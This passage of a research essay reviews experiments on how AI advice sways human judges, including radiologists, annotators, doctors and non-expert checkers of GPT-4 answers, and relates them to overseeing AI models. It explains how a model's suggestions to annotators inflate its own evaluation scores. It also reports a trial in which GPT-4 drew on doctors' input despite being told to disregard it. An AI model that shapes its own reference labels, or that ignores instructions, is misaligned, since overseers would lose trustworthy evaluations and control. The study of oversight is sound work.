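In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested how advice from a language model affected 20 radiology residents. They used ChatGPT to write 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, each with a description of the scan, an estimated cancer risk and an interpretation. Every case had two versions, one with an estimate that fitted the experts' view and one with an estimate that contradicted it, and the two estimates differed by 33 to 80 percentage points. The researchers assigned the versions at random, and no resident saw both versions of a case.

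This design avoids the problem of unequal cases, because each case appeared once with a good estimate and once with a bad one. Early-stage residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases with a good estimate and 45.3% with a bad one. When the patient had cancer, they chose correctly 92% of the time with a good estimate and 48% with a bad one. Advanced residents, all of whom had completed a rotation in breast radiology, did almost equally well with good estimates (90.7%) and bad ones (89.3%).

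The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced residents gave the good estimates a median of 5 and the bad ones a median of 1, so they could clearly tell the two apart. Early-stage residents gave medians of 4 and 3. They had some doubts about the bad estimates but apparently not enough knowledge to reject them. The experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show how much of the 32-point gap came from good estimates helping. It also provides little evidence about how persuasive a language model's ordinary mistakes are, since the researchers made sure the bad estimates were far off.

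Training in AI literacy may not prevent wrong AI answers from misleading people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, includes a trial in which a language model's wrong advice misled physicians who had received such training. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with weak designs, which cannot establish how large the harm is or how long it lasts.

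Physicians don't always follow a language model's advice, however. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself, so the physicians who had access to it would have scored much higher if they had generally deferred to it. Physicians can therefore give too little weight to good advice in one setting, even if they give too much to wrong advice in another.

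### How far experience protects

Five of these experiments compared judges with different amounts of experience. The rows below can show whether experience helped within each experiment, but not which AI system misled people most, because the experiments measured different things.

| Experiment | What the figures measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct ratings, with right and then wrong suggestions | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
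| Kim and colleagues | Ratings of "certainly no aneurysm", unaided and then with a false mark | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
| Rainey and colleagues | Correct diagnoses, before and after a wrong AI diagnosis | 59.0% → 49.4% | 68.6% → 64.3% |
| Pesapane's team, reported by AuntMinnieEurope | Altered recommendations followed, when shown first | 41.7% | 30.0% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct next steps, with good and then bad estimates | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |

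Experienced judges resisted wrong answers better in all five studies, but the size of their advantage is very uncertain because most of the groups were tiny. Pesapane's team had two radiologists at each level, and the difference between 41.7% and 30.0% is seven readings out of 60. Kim and colleagues had three at each level, so one unusually careful neuroradiologist could have shifted the result.

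Wrong answers also misled experienced people in some of the experiments. The very experienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues did far worse with wrong suggestions than with right ones, and the screening readers who missed so many unmarked cancers had been in practice for years. Specialist knowledge may help more against a false mark than against a missing one, because an expert who looks at a marked spot can recognise a harmless loop in an artery, but has to find an unmarked problem without any prompt.

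Novices might follow wrong answers more often than experts even if they were no more biased. Suppose two readers think a scan is clear, and then a system that is right 75% of the time marks a problem on it. By the odds rule, a novice who was 60% sure the scan was clear should now be only 33% sure and change the verdict, while an expert who was 95% sure should still be 86% sure and keep it.

### Bias or misplaced trust

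Like the student-prediction experiments that Collins criticised, most of these experiments can't separate anchoring from reasonable trust in a system that the researchers had presented as good. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the system's suggestions were right on all of the first ten mammograms that radiologists read. Someone who had no idea how accurate a system was, and then saw it get ten out of ten right, could reasonably put the chance that its next answer would be right at about 92%. (Laplace's rule of succession adds one to the successes and two to the attempts, which gives 11/12.) The suggestions were right in only 70% of the cases that followed, but the radiologists had no warning of this and could discover it only by trusting their own reading over the system's.

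Kim and colleagues likewise showed readers five correct examples beforehand, partly to "cultivate trust in the tool's accuracy". They also told readers to look at the software's marks before the original images. The study is therefore a good test of what happens when trust is misplaced, but not of whether readers trusted the software more than they should have.

Choosing cases for their errors can have a similar effect. Taib and colleagues used 60 screening cases, 40 with cancer and 20 without. The software marked 26 of the cancers (65%) and 14 of the cancer-free cases (70%), so the presence of a mark gave almost no indication of whether the patient had cancer, although its position and score might still have been useful. A reader who knew this should have ignored missing marks. But the researchers had picked these cases because the software failed on so many of them, and readers who expected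 it to do as well as in ordinary screening would have had good reason to find an unmarked image reassuring.

A verdict can change even when the judge's opinion hasn't. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark made by the software for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. We therefore can't tell from verdicts alone whether the software convinced a doctor or the doctor feared a lawsuit.

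An additional group could help separate these explanations. Its members would see the same wrong suggestions but also be told truthfully how often the system would be wrong on these cases. If they followed the suggestions much less often than the original group, misplaced trust would explain most of the effect. If they followed them almost as often, bias would be the more likely explanation.

### Tasks without a clear right answer

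Many judgments can't be checked with a test like a biopsy, at least when the judge has to decide. In two experiments that predate most of the medical ones, online workers read profiles of 40 real defendants from Florida and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. In the first experiment, one group of 75 workers saw only the profiles, while another also saw risk scores from COMPAS, software that many US courts use. The scores made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 54.2% without them and 51.0% with them. COMPAS alone was right 65.0% of the time.

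Seeing the scores hadn't made workers more accurate, but it did influence their ratings. In the second experiment, the researchers lowered the displayed scores by three points for some workers and raised them by three for others, keeping them between 0 and 10. Workers who saw the lowered scores rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 on average, and those who saw the raised scores rated the same defendants at 5.96. The researchers called this effect anchoring. But the workers believed they were seeing the output of real risk software, so they were justified in moving their ratings somewhat towards it.

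Other tasks have no single right answer even in hindsight. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied one such task, annotation, in which people label pieces of text, often to train or test a language model. In their preregistered experiment, 410 annotators produced more than 7,000 annotations. The main part used 200 excerpts from group conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism" and "getting back to normal". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

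Some annotators worked without suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. The suggestions appeared as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as highlighted options in the form. Groups of five annotators endorsed 40% of GPT-4's labels when they hadn't seen its suggestions, and between 81% and 87%, depending on the presentation, when they had. In a partial repeat with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, the figure was 65%.

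The annotators do not seem to have been rushing. Those with suggestions took at least as long per excerpt as those without, partly because they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group. Annotators who saw only the label "Suggested tags", with no mention of a machine, also adopted the tags readily, so a special faith in machines can't be the whole explanation.

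It is less clear whether the suggestions made the labels worse. An annotator with 20 labels to consider may overlook one that fits, and a suggestion would help them notice it. Unaided annotators also often disagreed with each other, so their labels are not a reliable standard for accuracy. But the suggestions did change what a researcher would conclude from the data. One label, "basing decisions on data", was for people who gave this as a reason for their choice about vaccination. The unaided annotators applied it to four excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions in plain text applied it to 19. A health department would think this motive was rare from the first set of labels, but fairly common from the second.

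### How a model can raise its own score

The shift in labels becomes a more serious problem when developers use those labels to test the model that suggested them. Developers score a model by comparing its labels with a reference set that people have approved. Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are in the reference set with the share of reference labels that the model found. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

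Suppose, for example, that a model applies the label "mistrust" to 20 excerpts. Unaided annotators also apply it to 20, but the two sets share only 10 excerpts. The model's F1 score for this label is 0.5.

1. The developers ask a new group of annotators to build the reference set, and show them the model's labels to save effort.
2. The annotators accept the label on eight of the ten excerpts that only the model had chosen. They also drop it from four of the ten that only people had chosen, because the model didn't suggest it there.
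3. The reference set now has 24 excerpts with the label, and 18 of them are on the model's list.
4. The developers compare the model's 20 labels with these 24 and get an F1 score of 0.82.

The model scored higher without improving because the developers compared its labels with a reference set that it had helped to write. If they train the next model on that set, that model will learn to reproduce the first model's labels and will score well for doing so.

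Taking a majority vote doesn't solve this, because voting reduces mistakes that people make independently, and these annotators have all seen the same suggestion. Suppose each of five annotators would apply a doubtful label 20% of the time when working alone. If they decide independently, at least three of them will choose the label only about 6% of the time. If a suggestion raises each person's chance to 60%, a majority will choose the label about 68% of the time, so voting strengthens the suggestion's effect.

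Using a different model for the suggestions might not be enough either. Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama's labels at 0.44 against those of unaided annotators and 0.62 against GPT-4's, so by this measure its labels were closer to GPT-4's than to people's. Annotators who follow one model's suggestions may therefore produce a reference set that inflates other models' scores as well.

Showing annotators the same suggestions also makes them agree more, so poor labels may not produce the disagreement that researchers commonly take as a sign of unreliability. Five unaided annotators unanimously endorsed 8% of GPT-4's labels. When those labels were already highlighted on the form, all five endorsed 38%.

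## Seeing the answer before or after forming a view

Judges should move towards the answer of a system that is usually right, so this movement alone can't establish bias. A better test is to give two groups of judges the same answer and evidence, and vary only whether they see the answer before or after forming a view.

### Why order should make no difference

A consistent reasoner would reach the same probability whether they saw the answer before or after forming a view, because log-odds add up to the same total in any order. The table shows the Lojban judge's two pieces of evidence in both orders: a system with 75% accuracy chose A, and the speaker objected to A.

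| Order | Probability of A at the start | After one piece of evidence | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's answer, then the objection | 50% | 75% | 43% |
| Objection, then the system's answer | 50% | 20% | 43% |

If judges who saw the answer first finished at 60% on average, and judges who saw it last finished at 35%, at least one group must have made a mistake. Researchers could conclude this without knowing how accurate the judges thought the system was. Judges who believed it was right 90% of the time, for example, would finish at 69% in both orders. The test therefore avoids Collins's objection, because trust in the system, whether reasonable or misplaced, should affect both groups equally. For the same reason, the test will miss errors that both groups share, such as overrating the system by the same amount.

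It is hard to change the order and nothing else. A judge who already has the answer may look up fewer words, and then the two groups no longer have the same evidence. Looking up fewer words may be careless, or it may be a sensible way to save effort. Collins mentions an argument by Griffiths and colleagues (2015) that starting from an anchor and adjusting can be the best strategy once the effort of thinking is taken into account. Judges who form a view first usually also have to write it down, and they may then stick to it because they have committed themselves.

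### Measuring anchoring without changing the order

A pathology experiment shows why researchers need the order test. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI's figure on the screen. In both rounds, they had only ten seconds each for half of the images. The researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted sum of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's figure.

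| Images | Weight on own earlier estimate | Weight on the AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second limit | 0.50 | 0.48 |

On these weights, raising the AI's figure by ten points would raise the final estimate by 4.4 points. The researchers took this as evidence of anchoring and concluded that time pressure made it stronger. But people should also give a weight of about one half to an independent adviser who is about as accurate as they are. The AI's figures reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

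The model may also overstate the AI's influence. After two weeks, the experts were presumably judging each image afresh. Suppose the true share of tumour cells is 50%, an expert said 40% in the first round, and the AI says 52%. If the expert ignores the AI and now says 48%, they will seem to have moved most of the way to the AI's figure, although they have only come closer to the truth. Over many images, the model would therefore give the AI's figure some weight even if nobody had looked at it. Time pressure could make this problem worse, because it made the experts' earlier estimates less accurate and so less useful for predicting their later ones. A group that did both rounds without the AI would have shown how much of the weight came from this effect.

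The same doubt applies to the study's count of changed verdicts. A DNA test that often follows this kind of estimate needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers checked whether each estimate met that threshold. In 38 of 560 cases (about 7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of the threshold in the first round switched to the wrong side, matching the AI. In 29 cases, an expert switched from the wrong side to the correct one, again matching the AI. The time limit didn't change how often experts switched to the wrong side with the AI, but their average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it.

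### An order test with radiologists

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared showing people an AI system's answer before and after they formed a view. They asked veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and report which of 33 possible findings each one showed. The AI system gave its confidence in every finding and flagged those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output alongside the X-ray from the start. Another eight recorded all their diagnoses before seeing the output, and could then revise them. The researchers treated the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the correct answer.

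| | Answer-first | Judge-first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings that radiologists reported | 7% | 8% |
| Correct diagnoses, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Correct where the AI was right, clearest findings | 96% | 94% |
| Correct where the AI was wrong, clearest findings | 62% | 66% |

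The "clearest" findings are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, so the majority view is most reliable there. Radiologists in the judge-first group agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The overall difference in agreement was statistically significant but only two percentage points, largely because most findings were plainly absent and everyone agreed about them. The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance.

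Findings rated just above and just below the AI's flagging threshold allow a sharper comparison. A finding that the AI rated at 61% was flagged and one that it rated at 59% was not. Both groups could eventually see the percentages, so the flag added almost no information. Radiologists in the answer-first group reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% in the judge-first group. The judge-first group hardly changed its diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, so its 15-point rise presumably reflects real differences between the findings. The answer-first group's rise was 13 points larger, probably because of the flags.

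The extra agreement came mainly from findings that did not need immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, the two groups reported it 76% and 65% of the time, compared with 67% and 65% for flagged findings that did need immediate care. Radiologists may have looked more carefully for themselves when more was at stake. However, the researchers split the findings this way only after seeing the main results, so another study needs to confirm the difference.

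Other experiments on order have had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite three with laypeople. Recording a prediction first made people slightly more accurate overall in one and less reliant on wrong advice in another. In the third, order made no detectable difference. Order also mattered little in the mammography experiment by Pesapane's team. Radiologists adopted altered recommendations about as often when they had already read the mammogram correctly as when they saw the recommendations before deciding.

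### How rarely people revise a recorded view

The radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's output made 10,560 diagnoses and changed 70 of them afterward. When they had disagreed with the AI, they kept their own view about 95% of the time. A consistent reasoner might do the same with an unreliable AI, and this AI's flags were unreliable. Only 52% of the findings it flagged were present according to the majority view, so radiologists who resisted a flag often had good reason.

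The radiologists who judged first had much less reason to keep findings that the AI had not flagged. Of every thousand findings, about 69 were present, and the AI missed about 12 of them. The judge-first group reported about 71 unflagged findings per thousand, so at least 59 of those were absent according to the majority. Yet after seeing the AI's output, these radiologists withdrew only 18 unflagged findings in total and kept about 750. Some of the 750 may have been defensible, since the researchers had chosen X-rays on which radiologists tended to disagree. But as far as the study shows, judging first protected the radiologists from some of the AI's mistakes by making them almost unresponsive to its corrections.

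The radiologists also said, for each finding, whether they would ask a colleague for a second opinion, and judging first weakened this safeguard. When they reported something the AI had not flagged, the answer-first group wanted a second opinion 11% of the time and the judge-first group 6%. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 22% and 9%. Disagreement with a fairly accurate system is a good reason to look again, but radiologists who had already committed to a judgment seem to have treated it as less of a warning. The rates varied widely between radiologists, and some never asked for a second opinion.

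### When people push away from advice

Seeing advice first can make people less likely to give an answer close to it. In five studies, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015, *Pushing away from representative advice*) found that people who saw advice before forming a judgment gave fewer answers close to it than people who judged first and then revised.

*Some Advice on Advice*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes two of the experiments. In one, 605 people guessed the age of a person in a photograph and earned a bonus for coming within three years. Half saw a suggested age before they saw the photograph, while the others guessed, saw the suggestion, and could then change their answer. Everyone believed the suggestion came from one other participant, but it was the median of many people's guesses, which made it good advice. Those who saw it first had less confidence in it and tended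 to settle on an age somewhat above or below it.

Suppose the suggestion is 41. Someone who has already guessed 42 learns that a stranger came to nearly the same figure, and can confidently answer 41 or 42. Someone who saw 41 first can't tell whether they would have said 42 or 50 without it, so they don't get this reassurance. They may suspect that the stranger's guess is off by a few years and answer 45. In another of the studies, people who saw the advice first were also more likely to look for further cues, so an early answer doesn't always make people less careful.

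If people judge differently depending on whether they see the AI's answer before or after forming a view, that is better evidence of bias than a shift towards the answer, but it isn't proof. A judge who decides first learns what they think when nobody has influenced them. Someone who knows that seeing an answer early affects their impressions could reasonably treat the two orders differently.

In the other experiment, with 1,232 people, some suggestions were badly wrong, such as an age of 20 or 60 for a man of 40. People who saw these first stayed too close to them. Overall, people answered more accurately when they judged for themselves before seeing a suggestion, because they were less influenced by bad suggestions and didn't shift their answers away from good ones. Both orders gave better answers than no advice.

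As in the radiology experiment, bad advice had more influence when people saw it first. The results differ for good advice, since the radiologists who saw correct answers first agreed with them more. The type of answer may explain the difference, because people can move a few years away from a suggested age and still make use of it, while a radiologist can only report a finding or not. People may also think it unwise to copy one stranger's guess exactly, but be willing to copy the answer of an AI system that their employer is considering for use.

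### When one's own view gets in the way

Forming a view first can make people less accurate if the advice is much better than their own opinion. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked 67 students to estimate the calories in 20 foods. Some students gave an estimate, saw the estimates of five other people, and then gave a final answer. The rest saw six people's estimates for a food that they knew only by a letter, such as "D". The students who didn't know what the food was had an average error of 66 calories, compared with 76 for those who did. Students who gave their own estimate first left it unchanged 52.5% of the time.

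In a later experiment with 92 people, one group estimated the calories in a food from five people's advice alone, then learned what the food was and could revise their estimates. Their final answers were off by 66 calories on average, compared with 78 for people who knew the food from the start. Averaging the five pieces of advice would have given an error of about 57 calories.

In that experiment and one other, the people who knew the food from the start did worse even though they never recorded an initial estimate, so commitment to a written answer can't fully explain these results. Knowing the question was enough for these people to form a view and favour the advice that fitted it.

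Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel gave students advice from five or six other people at once, and an average of that many opinions is usually better than any one person's. The students should have given their own view about a sixth of the weight, but they gave it far more. A judge who works with a much more accurate AI system is in a similar position, at least on questions where the judge knows nothing that the system doesn't. The age-guessing experiments, by contrast, suggest that forming a view before seeing the answer can help when people have useful evidence of their own, such as a photograph.

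### AI summaries and product reviews

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested whether the order in which people see an AI summary and customer reviews affects their opinion of a product. In their preregistered experiment, 278 people considered buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, they read Amazon's description and rated the product on a five-point scale. They then saw either an AI summary of customer reviews or four real reviews, rated the product again, saw the other source, and gave a final rating. The researchers rewrote each summary into a positive and a negative version, so the summary and the reviews sometimes conflicted.

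The AI summaries shifted people's attitudes toward the summary's position by about 0.89 points when people read them before the user reviews, but by only 0.39 points when they read them after. The reviews had about the same effect in either order. Wang and colleagues concluded that people anchor on the source they see first, and that only user reviews can override an existing anchor.

An unbiased reader might show some of the same pattern. A summary condenses reviews, so it may add little for someone who has just read four of them, while reviews add detail for someone who has read only the summary. The researchers also measured how far people's opinions moved after each source, not whether the order changed their final opinions. Comparing final ratings between the two orders would be a cleaner test, but it could show only that order changed people's opinions. There was no correct rating,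 so the experiment can't show whether people who followed the summary judged the product badly.

Participants also seemed to underestimate the summaries' influence. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. The two figures don't have to match, because a source can be influential without being helpful. Still, researchers should be wary of relying on judges' own accounts of whether an AI's answer influenced them.

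### Doctors and language models

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a partner in diagnosis. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed next steps.

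Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the analysis, which served as the unaided baseline, and 82% after. The trial had enough participants to detect a ten-point difference between the two orders, so the three-point gap could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

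The judge-first doctors were more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists. Their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. They may have been more willing because the system gave them arguments, while the radiologists had only flags and percentages. The system also criticised each diagnosis and set out where it and the doctor disagreed.

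However, the trial didn't test order alone, because the doctors' answers influenced the AI. Judge-first doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI drew on them even though the researchers had told it to disregard the doctor's input. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time in the judge-first group and 3% of the time in the answer-first group. Judge-first doctors may have scored lower partly because they got worse advice.

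A doctor who sees all three of their own diagnoses on the AI's list may feel more confident, but if the AI copied them, the agreement is no evidence that the diagnoses are right. Human advisers can be influenced in the same way. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* that people who think a decision through before seeking advice are more likely to mention their own view, which then anchors the adviser. Forming a view first therefore works best if the adviser can't see that view. With a language model, that means getting its answer in a separate conversation, since telling it to ignore the judge's view may not be enough.

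### When to ask for the judge's view first

Showing people the AI's answer first may give better results than having them judge first if only the final verdict matters and the AI is usually right. In the radiology experiment, seeing the answer first raised accuracy on the clearest findings by two points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when the AI was wrong. If those differences are real, showing the answer first produces more correct diagnoses whenever the AI is right more than two thirds of the time.

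If the verdict is meant to test the AI, having judges record a view before they see the system's answer is useful even if they revise it poorly afterward. The system's answer to an item hasn't influenced the initial label for that item, so developers building a reference set can score the model against the initial labels and still use the revised ones for other purposes.

Users may dislike the extra step. The veterinary radiologists in the judge-first group found the AI useful for 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% in the answer-first group, though with so few participants this difference could be due to chance. They also rated it 2.5 out of 7 for speeding up their work, compared with 4.2, even though both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. People who think the first step wastes their time may rush it, and forming a first view carelessly gives little protection against bias.

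A careful judge may not have much of a first view to record either. None of these experiments involved people overseeing AI models. Those people may face questions as far beyond their knowledge as the Lojban sentences were for the judges here. For them, it may matter more whether they see the answer before or after they look for evidence.

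## Checking an answer one has already seen

A judge who knows nothing about a question can still research it. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, judges researched the question after seeing the AI's answer, as someone checking a model's work usually would. This experiment comes closest, of those described here, to testing how knowing an answer in advance affects the oversight of AI models.

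### Sixteen hours of research

The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had all completed a short version of the task. Over several weeks, each freelancer answered 48 two-option questions, 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Few had any background in these subjects. The law questions came from a preparation book for the US bar exam and the surgery questions from a textbook. The researchers reworded both so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the question into a search engine.

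Judges gave a probability for each option before seeing the AI's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. Each person did about 16 hours of research in total. The answers, with step-by-step reasoning, came from a 2023 version of GPT-4. It was right on 36 questions and wrong on 12 (three in each subject), but judges knew only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the judges, chosen at random, also received six research questions with each answer, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its reasoning.

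The experiment ran in two waves, and judges in both earned $17.50 per question. In the first wave, judges who ran out of ideas early had to spend the rest of the 20 minutes checking claims in the AI's answer. In the second, they could stop early and earned another $15 for each correct verdict.

| Correct verdicts | With research questions | Without research questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both waves (106 judges) | 73% | 74% |
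| First wave (67 judges) | 72% | 74% |
| Second wave (39 judges) | 75% | 74% |

Judges who skipped the research and copied GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%. The judges' scores were also close together. Among those without research questions, the standard deviation was four percentage points, or about two questions in 48. Scores would cluster like this if most judges approved the same answers.

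The research questions did not help. The one-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, and the spread of scores makes a benefit of more than about one point unlikely. In the first wave, judges with research questions were significantly less accurate, though only by about one question in 48. This disadvantage was not detected in the second wave, perhaps because of the bonus, the freedom to stop early, or the small number of judges.

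The quality of the research questions may explain part of this result. Experts in each subject reviewed the 72 questions that accompanied GPT-4's wrong answers, and thought 28 would probably lead a non-expert to helpful information. These included 10 of 18 in surgery but only 4 of 18 in Lojban. The wording of the questions could also favour the AI's answer. For the funeral sentence, GPT-4 suggested looking up *klaku* to see whether A "correctly translates" the crying, and *krixa* to see whether B "incorrectly translates" it.

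### Confidence in wrong answers went up

The judges learned something from their research. Among those without research questions, the odds they gave the correct option more than doubled between reading the AI's answer and finishing their research (a rise of about 0.77 in log-odds). But Recchia and colleagues also found that judges in both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after research, even when that answer was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, when judges lost $15 for every mistake.

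The researchers show the size of this rise only in a graph, but we can estimate it from averages they report. Take the judges without research questions, and compare their probabilities at the very start with those at the end. They moved 0.72 further, in log-odds, towards right AI answers than towards wrong ones. Their log-odds for the correct option rose by 1.17 on average. If *w* is the movement towards wrong answers, the movement towards right ones is *w* + 0.72. Three quarters of the AI's answers were right, and moving towards a wrong answer lowers the log-odds of the correct option, so:

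0.75 × (*w* + 0.72) − 0.25 × *w* = 1.17

This gives *w* = 1.26. For judges with research questions, the two reported figures are about 0.50 and 1.00, so *w* = 1.25. The research questions therefore made judges less sure of right answers but left them just as persuaded by wrong ones.

The table rests on an assumption needed to separate the effect of reading the answer from the effect of research. We assume that judges without research questions initially moved equally far towards right and wrong answers, because they knew little about the subjects.

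| Confidence in the AI's answer, starting from 50% | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After reading the answer | 69% | 69% |
| After research | 88% | 78% |

By these estimates, research raised the log-odds judges gave to wrong answers being correct by 0.46. If judges could already tell right answers from wrong ones a little on first reading, the rise must have been larger than that. The estimates come from rounded averages, but they show how judges could distinguish right answers from wrong ones even though their research made them more confident in both.

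### "No information which specifically disputed the answer"

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. They suggest that judges became more confident in the AI's answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. When asked to explain each verdict, judges often said that finding nothing against the AI's answer made it more credible. One judge, who had researched a medical condition using GPT-4's questions, found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right, although its answer was wrong.

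A one-sided search can easily turn up support for an answer. One participant's screen recording shows a Lojban dictionary entry for *krixa*, the word in option B, that defines it as to cry out, yell or howl and calls a person who does this "a crier". If GPT-4 had chosen B and told the judge that *krixa* means "cry", a judge who looked up only that word could have taken the entry as confirmation. The participant searched for *klaku* and *krixa* together, which gives a much better chance of noticing that *klaku* means weeping and *krixa* means shouting.

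The written explanations make this mechanism plausible, but they don't show how much of the rise it caused. The researchers chose especially clear examples to publish and did not report how many judges reasoned this way. Judges may also have reasoned this way about right answers, which would have led them to the correct verdict.

### What finding no contradiction is worth

A judge who searches for evidence against an AI system's answer and finds none can have good reason to become more confident in that answer. Suppose the system is right 75% of the time. If its answer is right, the judge finds no contradiction 90% of the time. If its answer is wrong, the judge still finds none 60% of the time, because the judge is an amateur with 20 minutes to search. These percentages are invented, but we can use them to calculate how each result should change the judge's confidence.

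| Result of the search | How often, if the AI is right | How often, if the AI is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contradiction | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 82% | +0.41 |
| A contradiction | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 43% | −1.39 |

A judge who finds no error should raise their confidence that the answer is right from 75% to about 82%. That update is reasonable even if the answer is wrong, so we can't tell from a single case whether a judge who became surer of a wrong answer was biased.

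Over many wrong answers, however, the successful searches should outweigh the unlucky ones. In this example, 60% of wrong answers gain 0.41 in log-odds and 40% lose 1.39, for an average change of 0.6 × 0.41 − 0.4 × 1.39, or about −0.31. Right answers gain about 0.23 on average. The judge's average confidence in wrong answers falls from 75% to 66%, even though most of the searches raise it.

This doesn't depend on the percentages chosen. Over wrong answers, the average likelihood ratio in favour of the AI's answer is always exactly 1:

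1. Each likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the AI is right, divided by its probability if the AI is wrong.
2. To average over wrong answers, we multiply each ratio by the probability of that result if the AI is wrong. This cancels the bottom of the fraction.
3. What remains is the sum of the probabilities of all possible results if the AI is right, which must be 1. In the example, 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.
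4. The logarithm of a number is never more than the number minus 1. Since the ratios average 1, their logarithms can't average more than 0.

The average change in log-odds is therefore zero if the search carries no information and negative if it carries any, however confident the judge was beforehand. *Bayesian inference does not lead you astray…on average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) proves a closely related result, that someone who weighs evidence correctly can expect the log of their probability for the truth to rise or stay the same. A working-paper version proves the same for the probability itself, so when there are two options, average confidence in the wrong one shouldn't rise either.

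On average, the judges became more confident in wrong answers, so either they weighed their evidence incorrectly or something about the experiment made the average misleading. This increase is stronger evidence of a problem than their research's failure to correct them, because an honest but weak search would also leave many errors uncorrected but would not, on average, make people more confident in those errors.

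### Could the rise have another cause?

The argument concerns the average over all the wrong answers a judge might face, and this experiment had only twelve. Having 106 judges doesn't make up for having so few answers if the judges all find the same web pages. Suppose that, in the example above, each wrong answer has a 40% chance of having a contradiction that every judge finds, and that otherwise no judge finds one. There is about an 8% chance that judges find contradictions for two or fewer of the twelve answers. In that case, average confidence in wrong answers would rise even if every judge weighed the evidence perfectly.

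The judges' probabilities suggest that the choice of questions mattered. In the researchers' statistical model, the log-odds of the correct option varied about three times as much between questions as between people. Repeating the study with a few dozen new wrong answers would therefore be more informative than repeating it with another hundred judges.

Another possibility is that the web misled people. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked Americans to judge recent news articles that professional fact-checkers had also rated. In a randomised experiment with about 1,700 people who saw false or misleading articles, encouraging them to search online raised the share who rated these articles true by 5.7 percentage points.

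In a second experiment, people rated an article, searched, and rated it again. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called a false article false changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed to false. Confirmation bias can't explain why people abandoned a correct initial belief. Aslett and colleagues found that the effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. Publishers of false stories often copy each other, so a search for a distinctive phrase may return several versions of the same claim.

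Fabricated stories are probably less common in surgery and contract law than in the news, but the judges may have faced a similar problem. GPT-4 learned from a lot of online text, so a common misconception could have caused both its wrong answer and the support that judges found for it. A website that gives a general rule but leaves out an exception could also mislead a judge, even if everything on it is true.

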